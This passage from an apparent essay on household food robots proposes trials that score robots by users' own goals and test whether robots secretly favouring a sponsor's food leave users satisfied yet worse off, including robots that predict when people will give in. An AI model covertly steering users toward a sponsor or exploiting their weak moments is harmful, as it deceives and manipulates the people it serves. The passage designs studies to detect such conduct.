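As in the trials suggested earlier, researchers would score the results by goals participants stated at the start, and ask about those goals again at the end. They would count everything people ate and bought, including outside the home, and record how much time and attention people had left for other things. They would also report how many households ended up worse off, because an average gain could hide people like the 12 who lost out on the soup.

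Researchers could test commercial influence with another group. Participants would know before joining that some robots might favour a sponsor's food, but not which ones, and could leave at any time. After three months, researchers would ask them to guess whether their robot was sponsored, then tell them the truth and replace the robots. If people with a sponsored robot were as satisfied as the rest but did worse by their own stated goals, regulators could not rely on customers to notice the problem.

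The comparison between fixed rules and calculation would matter most to the companies. If fixed rules worked as well as calculation, a robot could help people without recording how they slept or predicting when they would give in, and its maker would have no good reason to collect that information.
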